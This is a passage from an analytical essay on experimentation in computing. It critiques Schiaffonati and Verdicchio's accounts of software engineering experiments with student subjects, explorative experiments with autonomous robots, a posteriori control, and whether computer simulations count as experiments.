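| Reinhartz-Berger | 81 third-year students | Which of two modelling languages works better for web applications |
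| Shull | 18 undergraduates at each of two Brazilian universities | How well techniques for reviewing requirements work, and whether a packaged description of an experiment helps others to repeat it |

The Fenton study hardly belongs on this list. Fenton and his colleagues built a model of how defects arise and compared its predictions with what managers reported about finished projects. Nobody assigned the projects to different conditions or changed anything in them. By the strict definition from 2013, which requires a controlled context, the study tested a hypothesis but was not an experiment. Without it, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio would have only two examples of results that depend on personal opinion.

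They distinguish such results from ordinary mistakes in design. The Spanish students in the Genero study worked in their own language, but the Italians received an English translation, and some needed extra time to ask what sentences meant. An Italian translation would have solved this. In the Reinhartz-Berger study, the same modelling task came first on every sheet, so fatigue may have affected the second. The researchers could have reversed the order for half of the students.

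Schiaffonati and Verdicchio think other difficulties are intrinsic to using human subjects. The students in the Genero study rated diagrams on a scale from "very simple" to "very complex", and the people in the Karlsson study decided for themselves which requirements mattered more. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio think this reliance on personal judgment conflicts with the objectivity people expect of science.

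The objection is weak for the Genero study. The researchers wanted to know how much mental effort readers need to understand a diagram, and asking the readers is a sensible method, just as doctors ask patients to rate their pain. Each rating is personal, but another team can check whether diagrams with more lines get higher ratings. The Karlsson study is a harder case because it is difficult to say what the correct ranking of requirements would be apart from somebody's judgement. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio suggest using more subjects where possible. This reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of a bias that all the subjects share, as students on one course may well do.

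### Students in place of professionals

The researchers in these studies judge external validity by whether a result also holds in the software industry. Excluding Fenton's managers, the studies had 300 subjects, of whom only the 39 in Vokáč's experiment were professionals from companies. Such a small share was not unusual. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) found that 8 per cent of the 1,752 subjects in experiments published by three leading journals between 2015 and 2017 were professionals. An earlier review had found 9 per cent.

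The Karlsson study defended the use of students with Tichy's argument that if students do better with one technique than with another, professionals are unlikely to show the opposite. This is a modest claim, since it concerns only which technique works better and not by how much. Some evidence counts against relying on students even to detect a benefit. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews mixed results, including a study in which reading code helped professionals but not students. In another, undergraduates and junior consultants had trouble maintaining programs in a style that spreads the work over many objects, while graduate students and senior consultants coped better. The important difference in that study was skill, which varied among both students and consultants.

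In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025) had 62 undergraduates and 42 professionals fix bugs in the same version of the game Pac-Man. On average the students fixed 55 per cent of their bugs and the professionals 28 per cent, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes without interruption, while the professionals had six bugs, 45 minutes and three interruptions that imitated messages from a customer or manager. The students had also had training in fixing bugs and several earlier sessions. The median student and the median professional each fixed two bugs. At one of the three company sites, where the staff were younger and more of them had master's degrees, the researchers found no significant difference between the professionals and the students.

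Even a fair comparison of this kind would answer a different question from Tichy's. A new tool may help both groups equally even if professionals fix twice as many bugs as students, or help only one group even if both fix the same number. To find out whom the tool helps, researchers have to give it to some members of each group and withhold it from others. Romano and colleagues describe an earlier pair of experiments on test-driven development, a technique in which programmers write the test before the code. Students and professionals produced code of similar quality when the technique was new to them. This gives mild support to experimenting on students, at least when the method being tested is new to everyone.

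Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, complain that the long debate about using students as subjects has relied mostly on assumptions and anecdotes. They recommend statistical methods from medicine, where researchers also have to ask whether a trial's result applies to patients unlike those who took part. Suppose a tool helps beginners find six more faults in a program but helps experienced reviewers find only one more. An experiment in which 80 per cent of the subjects are beginners would show an average gain of five faults, but the average gain in industry would be 2.5 if only 30 per cent of reviewers there are beginners. To correct for this difference, researchers can estimate the gain at each level of experience and weight the results by how common each level is in industry.

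The correction works only if the researchers have measured every characteristic that both changes the tool's effect and differs between the sample and industry. Each kind of programmer must also have had some chance of taking part. Frattini and colleagues conclude that a team with plenty of students should focus on recruiting a few senior engineers. They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effect, and found nobody who had used it in software engineering. Their proposal is still more definite than a general warning about students.

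### Socio-technical systems and control

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio conclude from the gap between laboratory and industry that software engineering includes socio-technical systems, which depend on people, rules and institutions as well as technical parts. Their example, taken from a book on the philosophy of technology, is world civil aviation, which includes aeroplanes, computers and baggage trolleys, but also pilots, air traffic controllers, and intangible things such as air corridors, companies and regulations. An engineer can explain why a wing produces lift, but needs to know about rules and habits to explain why two aeroplanes don't try to land on the same runway at once.

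Software also has a social side. A company that wanted to sell an iPhone program at the time would naturally have chosen the programming language Objective-C, whatever its programmers preferred. An official committee process sets the rules of Java, and budgets limit how much testing a company can do. These examples show that institutions shape software, but not yet that experiments on software need a new concept.

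Schiaffonati and Verdicchio rely on a point about control from Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology. Kroes doubts that anyone can stand outside the system under study and intervene in it, as experimenters are usually thought to do, when the "experiment" is the introduction of a new technology into society. If a government tries out new rules for air traffic control, for example, the controllers may go on strike, the airlines may get the rules changed halfway through, and the ministry running the trial is itself part of the system. People may not even agree on where the system ends.

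Kroes, however, counts laboratory experiments in the social sciences among those that the experimenter controls from outside, though he notes that people who know someone is watching may behave differently. Vokáč and his colleagues chose the programs, formed the groups and set up the computers, and no subject could change the rules. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio concede that industry is "not directly involved" in such experiments at the moment. Their argument about control is therefore much stronger for future experiments inside companies than for the seven studies they analysed.

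Experiments of that kind are rare. In *The Who, What, How of Software Engineering Research* (2019), Storey, Ernst and colleagues classified 151 papers published in 2017 in the same journal and at a leading conference. Most of the papers claimed to benefit people such as developers, but most of the research did not directly involve people. The sample contained 16 laboratory experiments with human participants and only two field experiments, in which researchers intervene where people normally work. In one of these, the researchers built their tool for handling test alarms into a partner company's system and observed how its staff used it. Storey and colleagues point out that the field offers more realism but less control. For instance, a manager may move the best programmers to another project during a trial, and the researchers can do little to prevent it.

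### What is special about computing

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio conclude that software engineers need the tools of the social sciences to deal with people and institutions. They don't say which tools, and the experimenters already use several. Vokáč and colleagues randomly assigned people of similar background to different groups, varied the order of the programs, didn't tell the subjects what the experiment measured, and hid the subjects' identities from the person who graded the solutions. Wilson says anyone in public health would recognise the methods in the later replication by Krein and colleagues. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's advice is more useful for research inside companies, where interviews and long observation can show why people stop using a tool that did well in the laboratory.

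Psychologists and medical researchers have long run controlled experiments on people, so human subjects alone don't make computing a special case. Unlike researchers running a drug trial, though, software engineering researchers often have to make the alternative they test against. To test a design pattern, someone must write a second program without it, and if that program is badly written, the pattern will look good. This is a version of the earlier worry about designers who test their own creations, but education researchers also face it when they write two sets of lessons and compare them.

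Computing also changes faster than most of what psychologists and doctors study. A third of the subjects in Vokáč's experiment had less than a year's experience of object-oriented programming, the style the patterns belong to, so the results may not hold for programmers who learned it at school. Romano and colleagues did not let anyone use AI to fix the bugs in Pac-Man. This kept the two groups comparable, but the experiment doesn't show how they would compare at a company where programmers use AI every day.

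## Autonomous robots and computer simulation

An autonomous robot works without continuous human supervision, often in places its designers have never seen. Researchers who test one therefore gain realism but lose control, as they do in software engineering field trials. Schiaffonati used such robots as the main example of her new concept, the explorative experiment.

### What robotics papers report

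Schiaffonati, Verdicchio and Francesco Amigoni, of the Politecnico di Milano's robotics laboratory, presented an analysis of experiments in robotics papers at a workshop in 2012 and published a survey in 2014. For the survey they read 95 robotics papers published between 2002 and 2012 at a leading conference on autonomous agents, and judged them by the principles of "Computing and Experiments". They counted any report of a system that somebody had built and run as an experiment, a low standard that every paper from the last three years of that period met.

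The experiments were often thin. Only five of 81 papers reported a negative result. Sixteen papers linked to extra material such as data or videos, and five of the links were already broken in 2012. More papers used simulated robots than real ones. In one paper, the researchers sent a robot from random starting points to a target in two settings but gave only its average distance and speed, so readers could not tell whether the difference between the settings was due to chance.

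Schiaffonati later wrote that none of the experiments examined could properly be called controlled. The survey doesn't quite establish this, because it recorded whether researchers compared systems, used several settings and analysed their data statistically, but not whether they kept other factors constant. In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati make the more cautious claim that only a few came close to being controlled. That is easier to believe, since a team that runs a simulated robot with and without one component in the same simulated building has a good deal of control.

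Part of the explanation is that people in the field, as Amigoni and Schiaffonati observe, usually use the word "experiment" to mean a test to show that a system works, or works better than others built for the same purpose. Such a test may provide little evidence of how the system would work elsewhere. Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati argue in *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots* that a robot's performance in one setting is a poor guide to its performance in others, mainly because researchers choose unrepresentative settings. A robot that does well in the wide, empty corridors of a university may do badly in a hospital full of trolleys.

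### A robot meets a round obstacle

Suppose a robot has to travel from A to B, and its designers have programmed it to avoid obstacles with straight sides, but it meets a round one. Schiaffonati lists several things that can go wrong. The program may choose a bad way around the obstacle or contain a bug, and the robot may steer badly around it. Even if the program chooses the right movement, the robot may fail to carry it out because its wheels slip on the floor.

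Ordinary software tests can catch some of these errors, because a programmer can give the program known inputs and check the outputs. These tests cannot catch a slip, which depends on the wheels, the floor and the robot's speed. The errors also add up. After a small slip, the robot is not where its program has calculated, so it starts the next turn from the wrong place.

The designers could add round obstacles and slippery floors to their model, but Schiaffonati argues that they cannot list in advance everything else it lacks. She thinks this limit is intrinsic and not just a gap in present knowledge. Her example supports a weaker conclusion, that somebody has to discover which factors matter before anyone can control them. Once a robot has slipped on a wet floor, engineers can run a controlled experiment by testing it on the same stretch of floor wet and dry and keeping everything else fixed.

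### Explorative experiments

Schiaffonati calls the run that leads to such a discovery an explorative experiment, and defines it by three features. It tests a technical artefact. It investigates what the artefact can do in its environment when no proper theory is available, rather than testing a hypothesis. The experimenters cannot control all the factors from the beginning, so they exercise part of their control after putting the artefact into its environment.

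She treats these experiments as a special case of what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls directly action-guiding experiments. In a directly action-guiding experiment, the experimenters look for an outcome that people want, using an intervention that people might also use outside the experiment to achieve it. A painkiller trial qualifies because patients want less pain and doctors could prescribe the drug. A test of a robot that helps an elderly person at home also qualifies. Researchers do epistemic experiments, by contrast, to learn how the world works, and nobody need want the outcome for any other reason.

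Hansson thinks historians and philosophers have neglected action-guiding experiments, although such experiments are older than modern science. In their 2015 talk *The Science in Computer Science*, which adopts the notion of the explorative experiment, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio mention the glassmakers of eastern Syria, who experimented extensively with the composition of glass between the seventh and ninth centuries.

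Hansson's distinction supports only part of Schiaffonati's definition. It explains why testing an artefact differs from testing a theory, but the practical aim of a robot test is no reason to give up hypotheses or control. Clinical trials are directly action-guiding, and they are among the most tightly controlled experiments, with hypotheses that researchers state in advance.

Schiaffonati chose the term "explorative" to set her idea apart from "exploratory", a similar term in the philosophy of science. Friedrich Steinle used "exploratory" in 1997 for experiments in the early study of electromagnetism, when researchers looked for regularities without a well-formed theory to guide them. He and others were debating how far experiments depend on theory, but Schiaffonati thinks it isn't even clear what a theory in computer engineering would be. She does take from this literature the idea that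 some systems are too complicated to investigate by starting from a theory.

The comparison also reveals a gap in her argument. According to her own summary of Steinle, exploratory experiments can be highly systematic. Lacking a theory makes it harder to know what to control, but control is still possible. For example, someone who has no theory of magnetism can move a wire a little at a time, keep everything else in place, and note what a compass needle does.

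### Exploration in prize-winning papers

To show that roboticists already explore in this way, Amigoni and Schiaffonati reviewed 11 papers that won awards at two major robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. They found experiments with four exploratory purposes, though they admit that the boundaries between these purposes are fuzzy.

Some researchers wanted to see what effect a setting has. The builders of a robot that improvises jazz with a human musician varied how long the electric current ran and measured how loud each of the robot's strikers was. Others wanted to understand why a robot behaved as it did, or how it would cope with something new. One team had a robot and a person carry a table together, and observed what happened when the person unexpectedly paused. Another team trained a robot to handle soft foods and then gave it tofu, which had not been part of the training.

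The remaining purpose is to confirm "expectations or hypotheses", which fits badly with a definition that excludes testing hypotheses. For instance, a team whose robot learned to describe objects by touch reported results supporting the hypothesis that the method also works for completely new objects. Amigoni and Schiaffonati point out that such hypotheses have no solid theory behind them, and in their own definition they say only that the ultimate purpose is not to test a general theory. Their wording is more accurate but excludes much less. The researchers who tested design patterns on programmers ran controlled experiments, and they had no general theory either.

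Under their definition, experimenters also refine the intervention step by step, and there is no sharp line between designers and experimenters. Both ideas resemble the political scientist Christopher Ansell's account of "design experiments", which Schiaffonati and Verdicchio had quoted in their talk. In such an experiment, a city might introduce a rough version of a new service and improve it as problems appear, without trying to isolate the effect of any single change.

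Schiaffonati first introduced exploration as a further category beside Tedre's five uses of "experiment". In her work with Amigoni, she calls it a separate dimension, so a comparison of two robots, for example, can be more or less explorative. This works better because the same prize-winning papers contain examples of both Tedre's categories and exploration.

### Control after the fact

Schiaffonati did not want to call these experiments uncontrolled, and here she disagrees with Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. He describes the introduction of a new technology as an experiment in society, on society and by society. By Schiaffonati's account, he requires only that what people study result from an intervention and that learning be one of the aims. On this view, a city that allows delivery robots on its pavements partly to find out what happens is experimenting, even if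 nobody controls the conditions.

Schiaffonati accepts both conditions but thinks they leave out what separates experiments from other kinds of investigation. She wants to avoid the conclusion that social experiments happen all the time, whether or not anyone notices. Her solution is a posteriori control, which she says takes several forms. The experimenters choose what to investigate. They arrange the robot's behaviour for the experiment, and if the wheels slip they can account for that afterwards. They also measure the robot's performance, analyse and explain the data, and generalise from them.

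Most of this list also applies to careful observation. The researchers who recorded traffic on computer networks chose a question, measured the bursts, analysed them and drew a general conclusion without intervening in the network. Astronomers do the same with stars. If measurement and analysis are forms of control, these people control what they study, and control no longer distinguishes experiments from observation. The robot test still differs because someone put the robot there in order to learn from it, which meets van de Poel's two conditions.

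Schiaffonati's position is stronger if a posteriori control means control that comes later. Suppose a robot slips in a hospital corridor when the floor is wet and the battery is low. Measuring the slip more precisely won't show which of the two mattered, but the engineers can run the robot again with a full battery on a wet floor, and then with a low battery on a dry one. In these later runs they fix and vary factors as any experimenter does. The first run is then the first step of an experiment that becomes controlled as it proceeds, and it differs from observation because the engineers can go back and change things. Her remark that experimenters repeatedly use what they learn to improve the artefact supports this reading, but her list of weaker forms of control does not.

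This reading has a drawback, because a team that tries its robot once and only records what happened has not exercised that kind of control. Amigoni and Schiaffonati acknowledge the related danger that people could interpret the results of explorative experiments too optimistically because these experiments are hard to repeat and reproduce.

### Severe uncertainty

In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) applies the idea to what she calls severe uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that people can hardly express even as a probability. She imagines a gas leak in a building where several robots have to map the rooms and find victims. The rescuers can set up the robots to move slowly and communicate over long distances, or to move faster and communicate over shorter ones. According to Schiaffonati, nobody can currently predict which setup will do better in that building.

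The rescuers could, however, try both arrangements in a dozen training buildings. If the fast robots found more victims in 11 of them, that would be a good reason to choose speed, unless the damaged building differed from the others in some important way. The remaining uncertainty is about external validity, and more tests in varied buildings would reduce but not remove it.

Machine learning makes prediction harder still. A designer who writes the rules of a chess program can adjust them after a bad game, but when a program derives its own model from data, the designer no longer sets the details and often has to proceed by trial and error. Schiaffonati's example is neural networks that help a vehicle recognise places. Researchers learned only by running experiments that some networks trained to sort scenes into types did better than networks trained to recognise objects. This is good evidence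 that people need to experiment on such systems. But researchers can closely control a comparison of two kinds of network on the same task, even when the result surprises them.

In the same paper, Schiaffonati applies 16 ethical conditions that van de Poel proposed for experiments with new technologies to tests of rescue robots. The people in charge should be able to stop the test, perhaps with a large red button on the robot. They should start in small buildings without victims and gradually move to harder cases. Trapped people cannot give informed consent in advance, but a conscious victim should be able to refuse to let a robot carry them, and former victims could help plan the tests.

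Several of these conditions require control during the experiment, not just measurement and analysis afterwards. An experimenter who starts in an empty building and can stop the robot at any moment has control over what happens, even without being able to predict it. This control mainly limits harm and won't by itself show why a robot failed. But starting small also helps experimenters learn, because fewer things can go wrong at once. In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, a chapter that restates the framework, Schiaffonati says that how to better adopt it in practice remains an open problem.

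### Is a simulation an experiment?

Many of the robots in the 2014 survey existed only in computer simulations, which raises a question that Schiaffonati and Verdicchio had set aside at the start. In their 2011 conference paper, *Is Computer Science Made Scientific by its Experiments?*, they distinguished two ways in which people experiment in computing. Scientists run programs to get data about things they can hardly observe directly, such as galaxies, while computer scientists run them to decide between hypotheses about algorithms and programs themselves. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio excluded the first kind because simulating a galaxy is an experiment in astrophysics that uses computing as an instrument, so it does not help show whether computing is a science.

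That argument holds only if a simulation can be an experiment, which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), scientists began using computer simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. Its 2026 revision calls them indispensable in some disciplines. Some philosophers hold that simulation studies are literally experiments, and others reject this to different degrees. One argument for the claim is that someone who runs a simulation changes one factor, keeps the rest fixed and watches what happens, often without knowing the answer beforehand. An argument against it is that the result follows from assumptions that people put into the program. If a programmer gives simulated stars the wrong law of gravity, repeated runs will not reveal the error, but observing real stars might.

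Schiaffonati, in *Experimenting with computing and in computing*, takes a middle position. A simulation serves as an experiment when it has the same purpose as one, but not when a teacher runs it to illustrate a lesson. It can serve as an experiment because both require people to control the features they investigate. When there is little data and no secure theory, researchers revise the model based on its own results, and she regards such simulations as explorations too. Durán (2023), in *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations and Their Role as Exploratory Strategies*, also connects simulation with exploration that is not driven by theory.

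The appeal to purpose handles the classroom case well, since a teacher who drops a ball to illustrate a known law isn't experimenting either. It doesn't answer the objection about assumptions, because a researcher who runs a simulation to learn about galaxies is still studying a model of them. Simulations are also hard to group with her robots. Someone who simulates a robot can fix every factor in advance but doesn't see how it behaves on a real floor, while someone who tries a real robot in a damaged building sees how it behaves there but has little control over the conditions.

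### Simulated robots and robots as simulations

Datteri and Schiaffonati (2019), in *Robotic Simulations, Simulations of Robots*, compare two practices that seem very different. In one, researchers build a robot to learn about an animal. For example, researchers used RoboLobster, a 24-centimetre underwater robot, to test a simple idea about how lobsters find the source of a smell. It had a chemical sensor on each side, and a stronger signal on one side made the motor on the other side run faster, which turned the robot towards the smell. RoboLobster almost always reached the source from 50 centimetres away but almost always failed from one metre. Real lobsters do much better, so the researchers concluded that the proposed mechanism was too simple.

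In the other practice, researchers simulate a robot on a computer to predict what it would do. A team from Freiburg won a 2006 competition for virtual rescue robots. Its robots dropped small radio tags as they explored, so that they and their teammates could later work out their positions. In another study, 100 simulated robots of one kilogram each moved together in a circle or a ring while keeping at least 30 centimetres apart. No such group of 100 physical robots is reported to exist. Datteri and Schiaffonati therefore say that a simulation can be about a fictional system.

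These cases do not fit neatly into the 2011 division, which combined the questions of what people run and what they want to learn about.

| What the researchers run | What they want to learn about | Field that gains the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated galaxy | Galaxies | Astrophysics |
| A robot with a lobster's supposed steering mechanism | Lobsters | Biology |
| A simulated team of rescue robots | Rescue robots | Computing |
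| A real robot in a test building | That robot | Computing |

The simulated rescue team is an instrument, like the simulated galaxy, but the subject it is used to study belongs to computing. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio could keep their division if they sorted experiments only by subject. Simulations of robots would then count as experiments on computing, and the 2014 survey, which included them, would be consistent with the 2011 paper.

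In 2019 Datteri and Schiaffonati described simulating a robot that has not yet been built as a way to predict its behaviour. In 2023 they likened it to studies in which scientists use a simulation to test a possible mechanism, such as one that might produce the electrical signals of certain brain cells. Since there is no robot to observe, the engineers compare the simulated behaviour with the behaviour they want. If a company wants a robot vacuum cleaner that covers a room in 20 minutes, its engineers can simulate a proposed design to see whether it would. In a real example, researchers simulated a humanoid robot that had to hold its left hand still while swinging its elbow. They tried two control methods, and one worked better.

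This looks like a controlled experiment by Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's 2013 definition, because the researchers fixed the conditions and tested whether a design meets a specification. However, whether a robot built to that design would behave like the simulated one depends on whether the simulation represents the robot and its surroundings well enough. Datteri and Schiaffonati add that parts of the program unrelated to the robot, such as those that synchronize the program's modules, may distort the result, and that another design might do just as well.

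Simulation also cannot replace the trip from A to B. A simulated robot's wheels slip only if somebody has programmed slippery floors, so researchers can discover unexpected consequences of what the designers included, but not the effects of what they left out. Once a robot exists, researchers can check the simulation against it. One team had people steer real and simulated robots down a narrow corridor strewn with paper, wood and lava rocks, and found similar completion times and numbers of commands. This check is impossible while a robot is still a design, so its first run on a real floor will be partly explorative however well the simulated runs went.
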